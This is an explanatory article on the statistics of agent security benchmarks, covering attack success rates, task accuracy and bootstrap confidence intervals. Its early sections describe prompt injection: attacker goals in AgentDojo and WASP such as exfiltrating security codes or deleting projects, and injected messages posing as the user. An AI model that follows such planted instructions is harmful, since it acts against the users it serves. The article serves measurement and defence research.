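# Bootstrap confidence intervals in agent security evaluations, and when two systems can be called comparable

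## Attack success, task accuracy and what a confidence interval claims

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to act on a user's behalf, such as by reading a mailbox, browsing a website or making a payment. The model receives both instructions and data as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker who can add text to something the agent will read, such as an email or a forum comment, can therefore try to make the agent follow an instruction in that text. The planted instruction is called an injection, and the attack is called prompt injection or agent hijacking.

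Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well agents withstand such attacks. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test tasks with an automatic way of scoring them, and it usually produces two percentages. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, under the benchmark's definition of success. Task accuracy, which many papers call utility, is the share of user tasks the agent completes correctly, with or without an attack present.

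Attack success and task accuracy tend to be measured on a few hundred tasks or fewer, so chance affects both, and many papers now report a confidence interval for each. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) does so for a benchmark of 90 cases, and *MemForm* (2026) for attacks that poison an agent's memory. Both use the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times to estimate how much the score varies. *MemForm* presents its intervals as a description of benchmark variability, not as formal tests between every pair of models. An overlap between two systems' intervals does not by itself establish that the systems are comparable.

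### How an agent security benchmark works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024) simulates four settings in which an agent might work: an office workspace (with email, calendar and cloud drive), the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has its own suite of user tasks and a smaller number of injection tasks. A user task is an ordinary request, such as counting and summarising the appointments on a given day. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to email a security code from the user's inbox to a stranger. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same suite, and each pair is one security case.

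| Suite | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each case, the benchmark puts the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write and the agent will look while doing its job. The main attack in the 2024 experiments was a message written as if it came from the user, which asked the agent to carry out the attacker's goal before anything else. Once the agent has finished, two short programs inspect the simulated world. One checks whether the user's request was completed correctly, and the other checks whether the attacker's goal was met, for example whether an email was sent or money was moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

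The results include three scores. Benign utility is task accuracy on the 97 user tasks with no attack. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 pairs in which the agent does the user's task correctly without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of those pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal.

Neither attack success rate nor task accuracy is much use alone. In the 2024 results, Command R+ had an attack success rate of 0.95%, by far the lowest of the ten models, but it completed only about 25% of user tasks without an attack. GPT-4o completed 69%, and 47.7% of the attacks on it succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection has worked on them. A low attack success rate can therefore come from an agent that resists injections or from one that is too weak to carry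 them out, and task accuracy helps to tell which.

Those models are long out of date, but the benchmark is still in use. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) used it to compare agents that carry a long history of earlier work with agents that start fresh. The benchmark has also grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs. Much of the growth is in the workspace suite, which used to have 6 injection tasks. The *AgentDojo* page in Inspect Evals, a public library of evaluations, lists 14.

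*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests web-browsing agents on working copies of two websites, the code-hosting platform GitLab and the forum Reddit. The attacker has only the permissions of an ordinary member, who can open an issue or post a comment but cannot redesign the page. The test combines 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on the account, with two user goals per site and two ways of delivering the injection, for a total of 84 cases.

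WASP reports two attack success rates, one for how often the injection diverted the agent at all and one for how often the agent completed the attacker's goal. For OpenAI's o1 model the two rates were 85.7% and 16.7%, so an attack success rate means little without knowing what the benchmark counted as success. The counts can also be small. One configuration of GPT-4o completed the attacker's goal in one of 84 cases, a rate of 1.2%.

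### The population behind a percentage

People who read an agent's score on AgentDojo's 97 tasks want to know how the agent would do on similar tasks. Statisticians call that wider set of tasks the population, and the tested tasks the sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this idea to language models by treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions. The observed score is then an estimate of the model's average score over that super-population.

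One can also read a score as describing only the tasks in the benchmark. The February 2026 *New Report* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls performance on this fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and performance across the broader universe of similar questions generalized accuracy. Intervals for benchmark accuracy reflect only the agent's inconsistency, since the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the chance selection of tasks for the benchmark. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

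Most claims about agents are general. "Agent A is as safe as agent B" is almost always meant to cover more than 84 test cases. But the random sampling that would support a general claim usually didn't happen. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote their user tasks by hand to cover a diverse set of scenarios, which is a sensible way to build a benchmark but is not random sampling. The population is then unclear, and is perhaps the tasks that the same people would have written on another day. The bootstrap is a so-called non-parametric method, and Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) warn in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that even these methods depend on assumptions of random sampling, which are easy to write down but hard to satisfy or check.

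The overall attack success rate depends a good deal on the mix of tasks. Against GPT-4o, attacks in AgentDojo's Slack suite succeeded 92% of the time, while one injection task in the travel suite, in which the agent was told to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information, never succeeded. With more Slack tasks, the benchmark would have had a higher overall rate for the same agent. This is one reason NIST, after its own experiments on agent hijacking, advises evaluators to examine attack success for each task as well as in aggregate.

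### The standard error

Suppose all the same that the tasks are independent draws from some population. Score each task 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let p be the share of successes. The variance of a single result is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as p nears 0% or 100%. Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The square root of what is left is the standard error, the typical distance between the score on a sample and the score in the population:

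SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, because it shrinks with the square root of n. In large samples, the observed score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true score about 95% of the time, which gives the usual 95% confidence interval, p ± 1.96 × SE. Miller recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions next to every score.

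In the formula, n has to be the number of *independent* results, which is easy to get wrong. AgentDojo's 2024 results list GPT-4o's benign utility as 69.00% ± 3.61. The formula gives that half-width if n is 629, the number of security cases. But benign utility measures performance on 97 user tasks, and with n = 97 the half-width is 9.2 points, two and a half times as wide. Counting a user task once for every injection task in its suite adds rows to the dataset but no new user tasks.

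The "±" sign can mean different things in different reports. Inspect Evals lists the same model at 68.8% ± 4.8%, where the 4.8 matches one standard error on about 96 user tasks. The 95% interval therefore extends a little over 9 points in each direction, even though the "±" figure makes the precision look roughly the same. Before comparing two published intervals, a reader has to find out what each "±" stands for and what sample size it is based on.

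### What "95%" refers to

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure, and the 95% describes the procedure. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1934. Greenland and colleagues explain his definition this way: if people repeatedly compute 95% intervals in valid applications, on average 95% of the intervals will contain the true value. The share that actually contains it is called the coverage.

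If an agent's true accuracy across a population of tasks is 60%, and a thousand teams each draw 300 fresh tasks, run the agent and compute a 95% confidence interval, about 950 of the intervals will contain 60%. A team cannot tell from its own interval whether that interval is one of the 950.

People very often misread a particular 95% confidence interval, say from 56% to 67%, as having a 95% chance of containing the true value. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. Only about 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made no meaningful difference.

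In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey and colleagues call the misreading the "fundamental confidence fallacy". They say it confuses what is known before the data come in, that the procedure will succeed 95% of the time, with what is known afterwards, that the interval either contains the true value or does not. Suppose two of the thousand teams are unlucky in opposite directions and obtain intervals of 48.4% to 59.6% and 60.6% to 71.4% for the same agent. The intervals do not overlap, so the true value cannot have a 95% chance of lying in each.

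A 95% Bayesian credible interval does have a 95% probability of containing the true value, but computing one requires a prior distribution, which specifies how plausible each value was before the test. Without a prior, a confidence interval can be read more modestly as the range of values that fit the observed data reasonably well, if the model behind the calculation is right. Some statisticians would therefore rename confidence intervals "compatibility intervals". Lytsy and colleagues describe the vocabulary as still in dispute.

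The stated 95% coverage is a target that a procedure reaches only when its assumptions hold. With very few successes, or with groups of similar tasks, actual coverage can fall well below 95% even though the printed interval looks normal.

### Two agents and 300 tasks

The following example uses fictional agents and numbers to show the arithmetic, starting from the raw results. A benchmark has 300 web tasks, 60 on each of five websites, and each task comes with one injection. Agents A and B attempt every task once. For each attempt, the evaluators record whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

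| Tasks on which | Both agents | Only A | Only B | Neither | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agent completed the user's task | 156 | 30 | 12 | 102 | 186 (62%) | 168 (56%) |
| the attack succeeded | 10 | 14 | 8 | 268 | 24 (8%) | 18 (6%) |

A is the more capable agent in this sample, with 18 more completed tasks. It is also the less secure one, with 6 more successful attacks. If the 300 tasks count as independent draws, in spite of coming from only five websites, the formula gives these intervals:

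| Score | Agent | Observed | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | A | 62% | 2.8 | 56.5% to 67.5% |
| Task accuracy | B | 56% | 2.9 | 50.4% to 61.6% |
| Attack success rate | A | 8% | 1.6 | 4.9% to 11.1% |
| Attack success rate | B | 6% | 1.4 | 3.3% to 8.7% |

The accuracy intervals overlap from 56.5% to 61.6%, and the attack success intervals overlap from 4.9% to 8.7%. A paper that reported only these four intervals might call agents A and B comparable in both accuracy and security, but does the overlap justify that conclusion?

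## How a bootstrap interval is built from task results

The intervals for agents A and B came from a formula, but many papers on agent security compute theirs by simulation. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of programs that try to detect prompt injections, is typical. For each detector, a computer draws 1,000 resamples of the attack results and calculates the share of missed attacks in each. The range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these shares is the percentile bootstrap interval.

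### Letting the sample stand in for the population

To see directly how much a score varies, evaluators would have to draw fresh tasks from the population again and again. They rarely can, because they have one benchmark and no more tasks. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, suggested drawing from the sample instead. His procedure has three steps:

1. Treat the n observed results as a complete population in which each result has probability 1/n.
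2. Draw n results from it at random, with replacement, and compute the score again.
3. Use the variation in the recomputed score as an estimate of how much the real score varies from sample to sample.

"With replacement" means that each result goes back into the pool after the computer draws it, so a resample can include one task's result twice and leave out another's. Without replacement, every resample of n results would contain the same n results, so the score would never change.

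The bootstrap relies on a resample relating to the sample roughly as the sample relates to the population. Efron points out that if the sample matched the population exactly, the bootstrap would give exactly the right answer, so a sample that resembles the population should give a nearly right answer. But a resample can contain only tasks that are already in the sample. Hesterberg (2014) explains in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that the recomputed scores centre on the observed score. Agent A's will centre on 62% whatever its true accuracy is, and drawing more resamples doesn't add any tasks to the benchmark.

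### The percentile interval, step by step

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and completes tasks 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9, for a score of 60%. In pseudocode, the percentile method is:

```
results = [1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0]
n = length(results)
scores = empty list

repeat B times:
    resample = n random draws from results, with replacement
    add mean(resample) to scores

sort scores
lower = 2.5th percentile of scores
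upper = 97.5th percentile of scores
```

Anyone can do the first few rounds by hand with a ten-sided die. Three rounds might go like this:

| | Tasks drawn | Completed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample 1 | 7, 3, 3, 10, 1, 5, 9, 2, 7, 6 | 6 | 60% |
| Resample 2 | 4, 8, 1, 1, 6, 2, 9, 4, 10, 7 | 8 | 80% |
| Resample 3 | 5, 5, 2, 8, 10, 3, 6, 9, 3, 1 | 4 | 40% |

Resample 1 contains tasks 3 and 7 twice each and leaves out tasks 4 and 8. Resampling reuses the existing results without running the agent again, so thousands of resamples take seconds even when the original evaluation took days.

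With B = 1,000, the computer sorts the thousand scores and reads off roughly the 25th and the 975th. For these ten tasks they will almost always be 30% and 90%, so the interval runs from 30% to 90%. (How large B should be is a separate question, which has nothing to do with the number of tasks.)

### The binomial shortcut

The 30% and 90% are predictable because, for pass-or-fail results, the simulation approximates an answer that probability theory already supplies. Each draw from the ten results is a success with probability 0.6, and the draws are independent. The number of successes in ten such draws follows the binomial distribution, the same one that describes heads in ten tosses of a biased coin. In general, if p̂ ("p-hat") is the observed share of successes among n tasks, the number of successes in a resample follows a Binomial(n, p̂) distribution exactly, and the probability of k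 successes is:

P(k) = [ n! / (k!(n − k)!) ] × p̂ᵏ × (1 − p̂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For the ten tasks, this gives:

| Completed tasks in the resample | 0–2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of resamples | 1.2% | 4.2% | 11.1% | 20.1% | 25.1% | 21.5% | 12.1% | 4.0% | 0.6% |

Counting up from the left, the running total passes 2.5% at three completed tasks and 97.5% at nine.

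In 1979, Efron used zero-or-one data as his simplest example and derived the variance of the resampled score, p̂(1 − p̂)/n, without simulation. For a plain success rate, the bootstrap therefore gives the same standard error as the usual formula. The two methods can differ only in the shape of the distribution, since the formula assumes a normal distribution and the bootstrap uses the binomial.

Agent A completed 186 of 300 tasks, so its resampled counts follow Binomial(300, 0.62). The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are 169 and 202 tasks, which gives a bootstrap interval of 56.3% to 67.3%. The formula p̂ ± 1.96 × SE gives 56.5% to 67.5%, or 169.5 to 202.5 tasks. With 300 tasks, the two methods differ by only about half a task at each end.

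A reader can reproduce a paper's percentile interval from the success rate and the number of tasks alone. For a 62% success rate on 300 tasks, the spreadsheet formula BINOM.INV(300, 0.62, 0.025) returns 169 successes, which puts the lower end of the 95% interval at 56.3%. If the published interval is very different, probably either the resampled units weren't single tasks or the score isn't a plain success rate. A bootstrap interval on an ordinary attack success rate is no more rigorous than one from the standard formula, because the two are nearly the same apart from a little random noise from the simulation.

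The shortcut works only if each task has one pass-or-fail result and tasks are drawn independently, one at a time. It doesn't apply if tasks can receive partial credit or if evaluators resample whole websites.

### The basic, bootstrap-t and BCa intervals

Hesterberg writes that the percentile interval "has no particular derivation—it just works". Several alternatives use the same resamples but compute the interval differently. In the formulas below, s is the observed score, s* is the score in a resample, and L and U are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of s*.

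The **basic interval**, which Hesterberg calls the reverse percentile interval, starts from errors. In a resample, the error is s* − s, and it usually lies between L − s and U − s. If the real error (the observed score minus the true one) behaves in the same way, the true score lies between:

2s − U and 2s − L

The basic interval is the percentile interval flipped around the observed score, s. It corrects for bias, a tendency of the score to come out too high or too low. If resampled scores are systematically higher than s, then s is probably higher than the true score, and the basic interval shifts down to correct for this. The percentile interval shifts up instead, which doubles the error.

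For attack success rates, though, the flip skews the basic interval in the wrong direction. Agent A's observed rate is 8%. If its true rate were 11%, the standard error on 300 tasks would be 1.8 points, and the observed 8% would be only 1.7 standard errors away. If the true rate were 5%, the standard error would be 1.3 points, and 8% would be 2.4 standard errors away. A true rate three points higher fits the data better than one three points lower, so a good interval should extend further above 8% than below it. The percentile interval does this slightly, but the basic interval extends further below. Hesterberg recommends teaching the basic interval but not using it.

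The **bootstrap-t interval** deals with the changing standard error directly. In each resample, the computer also works out a standard error, SE*, and records

t* = (s* − s) / SE*

The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t*, here called t₁ and t₂, then replace the usual −1.96 and 1.96, and the interval runs from

s − t₂ × SE to s − t₁ × SE

For agent A's attack success rate, t₁ is −2.38 and t₂ is 1.82. The interval therefore extends 2.9 points below 8% and 3.7 points above it.

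This method needs a standard error for every resample. If no formula exists for the score, the computer has to run a second bootstrap inside each resample, so 1,000 resamples with 50 inner ones each means 51,000 in all. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, also warn that the method is sometimes numerically unstable and can produce very long intervals. Low attack success rates could easily cause this. In the WASP result where one attack in 84 succeeded, about 37% of resamples would contain no successful attack. Their standard error would be zero, and calculating t* would require dividing by it.

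The **BCa interval** (for "bias-corrected and accelerated") keeps the percentile idea but changes which percentiles to read. Instead of 2.5% and 97.5%, it uses:

lower percentile = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)) )

upper percentile = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ + 1.96)) )

Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve to the left of a given position, so Φ(−1.96) is 2.5%. If z₀ and a are both zero, the formulas give the ordinary percentile interval. Efron and Narasimhan (2021), in *Easy-to-Use Programs for Bootstrap CIs*, list three corrections BCa makes to the standard formula. It uses the actual shape of the resampled scores instead of assuming a bell curve, adjusts for bias through z₀, and adjusts for a changing standard error through a, the "acceleration".

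The bias term comes from the share of resampled scores that fall below the observed one:

z₀ = Φ⁻¹( share of s* below s )

If half of the resampled values fall below the observed value, z₀ is zero. Efron and Narasimhan give an example that measures how well a regression fits its data. Only 37.2% of the 2,000 resampled values fell below the observed value, which suggests that the measure tends to come out too high.

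The acceleration comes from leaving out one task at a time, a technique known as the jackknife. Let s₍ᵢ₎ be the score without task i, and let Uᵢ be n − 1 times the difference between the average of these n scores and s₍ᵢ₎. Then:

a = Σ Uᵢ³ / ( 6 × (Σ Uᵢ²)^(3/2) )

For a plain success rate, Uᵢ is just the task's result minus the average result, and a measures how lopsided the results are.

Pass-or-fail data cause a problem with z₀, because many resamples have exactly the observed score. For agent A's attack success rate, 47% of resamples contain fewer than 24 successful attacks and 8% contain exactly 24. Counting only the 47% gives a z₀ of −0.08, which suggests a bias that a plain success rate doesn't have and shifts the interval the wrong way. The statistics program MedCalc counts half of the ties as below the observed score. This raises the share to 51% and z₀ to 0.03. Since a is also 0.03,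 BCa uses the 3.6th and 98.4th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

Here are all five intervals for agent A, calculated from the exact binomial distribution so that simulation noise plays no part:

| Method | Task accuracy (62%) | Attack success rate (8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, p̂ ± 1.96 × SE | 56.5% to 67.5% | 4.9% to 11.1% |
| Percentile | 56.3% to 67.3% | 5.0% to 11.3% |
| Basic | 56.7% to 67.7% | 4.7% to 11.0% |
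| Bootstrap-t | 56.5% to 67.5% | 5.1% to 11.7% |
| BCa | 56.3% to 67.3% | 5.3% to 11.7% |

The choice of method hardly affects the interval for task accuracy. For attack success, the upper end of the interval is 11.7% with both bootstrap-t and BCa, and 11.1% with the formula. This gap is small, but it affects the end of the interval that a security team cares about, and it grows as successful attacks become rarer.

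In theory, the coverage errors of bootstrap-t and BCa shrink in proportion to 1/n as the sample size n grows, while those of the standard formula shrink only in proportion to 1/√n. DiCiccio and Efron derive this for scores that vary smoothly. A success rate can change only in steps of one task, so the theory is only a rough guide here.

### When the bootstrap is worth using

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for an ordinary benchmark average. The central limit theorem, which justifies the ± 1.96 formula, applies to any average of many independent scores with finite variance. He makes an exception for complicated sampling schemes and scores. He is clearly right about a plain attack success rate from 300 tasks, as the half-task difference above shows. But agent evaluations report quite a few numbers that are not plain averages.

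One case where the binomial shortcut fails is an average across groups. If a benchmark has 100 tasks on one website and 20 on another, and both sites get equal weight, a success on the smaller site counts five times as much as one on the larger, so the score is no longer a simple count of successes. *MemForm* reports such an average, with equal weight for five types of memory poisoning. For the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average attack success rate is 58.8%, with an interval from 55.9% to 61.8%.

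*MemForm*'s attack success rate is also a ratio whose denominator can change between resamples. It counts only queries that the agent answers as intended both with no learned memory and with unpoisoned memory, because a query the agent fails without poisoning can't show whether the poisoning worked. One benchmark case can contribute several eligible queries or none, so *MemForm* recounts both the successful attacks and the eligible queries in each of 10,000 resamples of cases before dividing.

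Some scores combine security and task accuracy, and how they combine them determines which methods apply. If an evaluator counts a task as a "safe completion" when the agent finishes the user's task and the attack fails, every task gets a single yes or no, so the score is a plain rate and the binomial shortcut works. An evaluator could instead take the harmonic mean of task accuracy and the share of attacks that fail. For agent A that is 2 × 0.62 × 0.92 / (0.62 + 0.92), or 74%. This score is defined only for the whole benchmark, not for a single task, so the formula for averages does not apply. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, make the same point about the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of two measures of a classifier's accuracy. Calculus can give an approximate standard error for such scores. The bootstrap instead keeps both results for each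 task it draws and recalculates the harmonic mean for each resample, so the resamples reflect any tendency for attacks to succeed on the same tasks that the agent completes.

An evaluator might report the median number of attempts an attacker needs before an injection works, but no simple formula gives a median's standard error. Efron used the median to show that the bootstrap can work where the older jackknife fails, since the jackknife's estimate of a median's variance stays wrong however large the sample gets. In one of his simulations, with 200 samples of only 13 values each, the bootstrap's estimate of the median's typical error averaged 1.01, while the true value was 0.95.

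The same procedure works for the difference between two systems. If both agents attempted the same tasks, each task is drawn with both agents' results, and the computer records the difference in scores. Miller also gives a formula for this case, so the bootstrap is convenient here but not necessary.

The best argument for bootstrapping everything, including plain rates, is that a single procedure covers all of these scores. Hesterberg stresses that it works the same way for many statistics, with no new formulas to learn, and DiCiccio and Efron describe their algorithms as completely automatic. Bootstrapping also avoids the mistake of choosing the wrong formula. Miller found that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models had used the pass-or-fail standard error even for scores that take fractional values, which tends to make the intervals too wide. Bootstrapping takes very little computation compared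 with running the agents, so an evaluator loses very little by using it for a plain rate.

An automatic procedure can still give a bad interval. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with up to 100 data points, bootstrap intervals for the F1 score contained the true value less often than they should have.

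## How many resamples are enough

Two people who bootstrap the same 300 results will probably get slightly different intervals, because the resamples are drawn at random. This difference is simulation error, which shrinks as the number of resamples, B, grows. Sampling error comes from the chance selection of tasks and shrinks only if evaluators test the agent on more tasks.

Published papers use widely different values of B. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how reliably language models answer reworded questions, uses 1,000 resamples throughout. *MemForm* uses 10,000. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) uses 2,000 for ordinary intervals and 100,000 for stricter ones.

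### The simulation error of an endpoint

With unlimited resamples, the scores would have an exact 2.5th percentile, x. With only B resamples, the share of scores below x usually differs slightly from 2.5%. Each resample has a probability q = 0.025 of scoring below x, so the share has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/B). At B = 1,000, about 25 scores fall below x, with a standard error of about 5.

An error in the share has to be converted into an error in the score. The conversion depends on f(x), the density of resampled scores around x. Where scores are sparse, the endpoint has to move a long way to take in a few more of them, so the error is larger:

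simulation error = √( q(1 − q) / B ) / f(x)

If the resampled scores roughly follow a bell curve with standard error SE, the density at the 2.5th percentile is 0.0584/SE. The square root of 0.025 × 0.975 is 0.156, and 0.156 divided by 0.0584 is 2.67, so:

simulation error ≈ 2.67 × SE / √B

Agent A's task accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 points and an interval that extends about 5.5 points each way. The formula gives:

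| Resamples (B) | Simulation error of each endpoint | As a share of the half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.53 points | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.24 points | 4.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.17 points | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.075 points | 1.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.024 points | 0.4% |

The last column is the same for any benchmark score with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, because the half-width and the simulation error are both proportional to SE. With 300 tasks, each task changes the score by 0.33 points, so even at B = 1,000 the typical error is smaller than the effect of one task.

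Maheshwari (2026), in *Prediction or Persistence?*, measured this error directly. The study uses 27,000 trials from 704 videos to test whether video models can pick out the true continuation of a clip. Maheshwari recomputed 14 intervals with eight sets of random draws at each of several values of B. The least stable endpoint moved by ±0.086 percentage points at B = 1,000 and ±0.029 at B = 10,000. This drop is about threefold, close to the factor of √10, or 3.2, that the formula predicts. Maheshwari concludes that 10,000 resamples were more than enough and that even 2,000 would have been defensible.

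When the scores are lopsided, the 2.67 no longer applies equally to both ends. Hesterberg suggests bootstrapping the bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from the B scores already computed, finding the percentile in each, and measuring how much it varies. For an average repair time with an interval from 10.09 to 25.40, based on 10,000 resamples, he found a simulation error of 0.066 at the lower end and 0.141 at the upper end. The upper error was larger because the upper tail was longer and thinner.

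### Verdicts that change with the random seed

A computer generates its random draws from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same draws. Many evaluators fix the seed so that others can reproduce their intervals; *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* uses 42. A fixed seed makes the simulation error the same in every rerun but doesn't reduce it.

This usually doesn't matter, but it can when a decision depends on whether an endpoint is above or below a threshold. Suppose a company will deploy agent A only if the lower end of its accuracy interval is above 56.5%. The binomial shortcut shows that 2.55% of all possible resamples contain 169 or fewer completed tasks, so the exact lower end is 169 tasks, or 56.3%, and the agent fails. A simulation with B = 1,000 takes the 25th-lowest score, and by chance only 24 resamples may have 169 or fewer completed tasks. The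 lower end would then be at least 170 tasks, or 56.7%, and the agent would pass.

At B = 1,000, agent A passes with about 43% of seeds. At 10,000 it passes with about 36%, and at 100,000 with about 14%. More resamples eventually settle the calculation, but the company shouldn't rely much on the answer, because if agent A had completed 187 tasks instead of 186, the exact lower end would have been 170 and the agent would have passed. A report should describe a verdict that changes with the seed as borderline.

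In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained language models on text that expresses a chosen set of values from the start of training. They then measured, among other things, how often attacks got the models to comply with harmful requests. Most of their intervals use 2,000 resamples and a fixed seed. The intervals for how the benefits change with model size still depended on the seed at 2,000, so they used 10,000 resamples for those results, which cuts simulation error by a little more than half.

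### Extreme percentiles

Researchers who make many comparisons at once often use intervals with confidence levels above 95% to limit false alarms. The endpoints of such intervals are percentiles further out in the tails, where fewer resamples fall. For a 99% interval, the 2.67 in the formula becomes 4.88, so the same precision takes more than three times as many resamples.

*Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning* (2026) reports intervals at 98.75% and 99.375%. With 1,000 resamples, only about six would fall below the lower end of a 98.75% interval, and about three below that of a 99.375% interval. One unusual draw could then shift an endpoint noticeably. The researchers raised the number of resamples to 20,000, which leaves about 125 and 62 below the lower ends.

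Even 100,000 resamples can be too few. Itkin compared ways of predicting opinions in simulated groups of AI agents and made 28 comparisons, so he used the percentile at 2.5% divided by 28. Only about 89 of 100,000 resamples fall below it, and the 2.67 becomes 9.8. Itkin then repeated all 28 calculations with ten new seeds. In 26 comparisons, the verdict on whether the interval included zero never changed. In one of the other two, the original interval barely excluded zero, with a lower end of 0.00001372, but eight of the ten new intervals included it. Itkin kept the original intervals in the results and reported that these two verdicts were not numerically robust. This is a good approach, because replacing an interval after seeing several alternatives would let a researcher choose the most convenient seed.

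### Rules for choosing B

Hesterberg reports that Efron and Robert Tibshirani suggested in 1993 that 200 resamples, or even 25, were enough for a standard error and 1,000 for a confidence interval. Computers were slower then, but the advice also relied on simulation error adding little to the total error. If other evaluators tested agent A on 300 fresh tasks, the endpoints of its interval would typically move by about 2.8 points. Simulation error with 1,000 resamples raises this only to 2.81, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

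Hesterberg prefers to treat the data as given and look at simulation error alone. "Data is valuable, and computer time is cheap," he writes, and people who analyse the same data shouldn't reach different conclusions because of random draws. He asks for a 95% chance that the share of the full bootstrap distribution below the computed endpoint is within a tenth of its target, or between 2.25% and 2.75%. This requires:

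1.96 × √( 0.025 × 0.975 / B ) ≤ 0.0025

The solution is B ≥ 14,982. Hesterberg rounds this to 15,000 and recommends 10,000 for routine use, with more if a result is borderline. He adds that a small B does not necessarily hurt coverage, because intervals that are too short and too long roughly balance out. He compares this to tossing a coin to choose between a 94% and a 96% interval, where the average coverage is right but the endpoints vary for reasons unrelated to the data.

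Other rules concern p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference, and a bootstrap test estimates it as a share of resamples. Andrews and Buchinsky (2000), in *A Three-Step Method for Choosing the Number of Bootstrap Repetitions*, let the researcher set an acceptable percentage error and then work out B. For a p-value p and an acceptable error d, with 95% assurance, their formula is:

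B = 3.84 × (1 − p) / (p × d²)

This formula is Hesterberg's inequality rearranged, so p = 0.025 and d = 0.1 again give 14,982 resamples. With the same d, a p-value of 0.05 requires about 7,300, and 0.001 requires about 384,000. Small p-values need more resamples because few resamples are extreme enough to count toward them. At B = 1,000, a true p-value of 0.001 corresponds to one such resample on average, and a simulation could easily produce none or three.

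The researcher doesn't know p in advance, so the method uses a rough p-value from a standard formula to choose a first B. The computer then draws that many resamples, recalculates p, and draws more if the new p-value requires a larger B.

Davidson and MacKinnon (2000), in *Bootstrap Tests*, object that this spends the most computation on tiny p-values, where the verdict is least in doubt. If a researcher only wants to know whether p is below 5%, their own procedure is cheaper:

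1. Draw 99 resamples and estimate p.
2. Use the binomial distribution to check whether the estimate is clearly above or clearly below 5%. If it is, stop.
3. Otherwise, increase B to 199, then 399, and so on, roughly doubling each time up to 12,799.

A bootstrap test can stop resampling once p is clearly above or below 5%. If 11 of the first 99 resamples are more extreme than the real result, p is almost certainly above 5%, because a true p-value of 5% would produce 11 or more only 0.4% of the time. In one set of simulations, stopping this way took 1,974 resamples on average and disagreed with a test using infinitely many resamples in 0.85% of datasets. Always using 1,999 resamples led to disagreement in 2.12%.

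Davidson and MacKinnon also found that too few resamples make a test less likely to detect a real difference. In their worst case, a test at the 1% level detected a difference 50% of the time with 99 resamples, compared with 62% for an ideal test. To keep this loss below about one percentage point, they suggest at least 399 resamples for a test at the 5% level and 1,499 at the 1% level.

The same stopping rule works for a confidence interval if evaluators count the resamples on the wrong side of the line and compare their share with 2.5%. For agent A and the 56.5% requirement, the true share is 2.55%, so evaluators would usually reach 12,799 resamples without a clear answer. The rule allows stopping early only when the verdict is clear, whether pass or fail, because adding resamples until the agent passes would be cheating.

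The best choice of B also depends on how long each resample takes. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that book taxi rides, uses 10,000 resamples for some analyses, 5,000 for others and 2,500 for its score's penalties for unnecessary steps, where each resample requires refitting a statistical model. Han and colleagues note that the intervals for these penalties had not changed since an earlier run with 500 resamples, which they take as confirmation that 500 was already stable. This is plausible because they round to two decimal places. The penalty for an extra tool call has a 90% interval from 0.09 to 0.16, and at B = 500 its endpoints would typically vary by about 0.002, which rounding would often hide.

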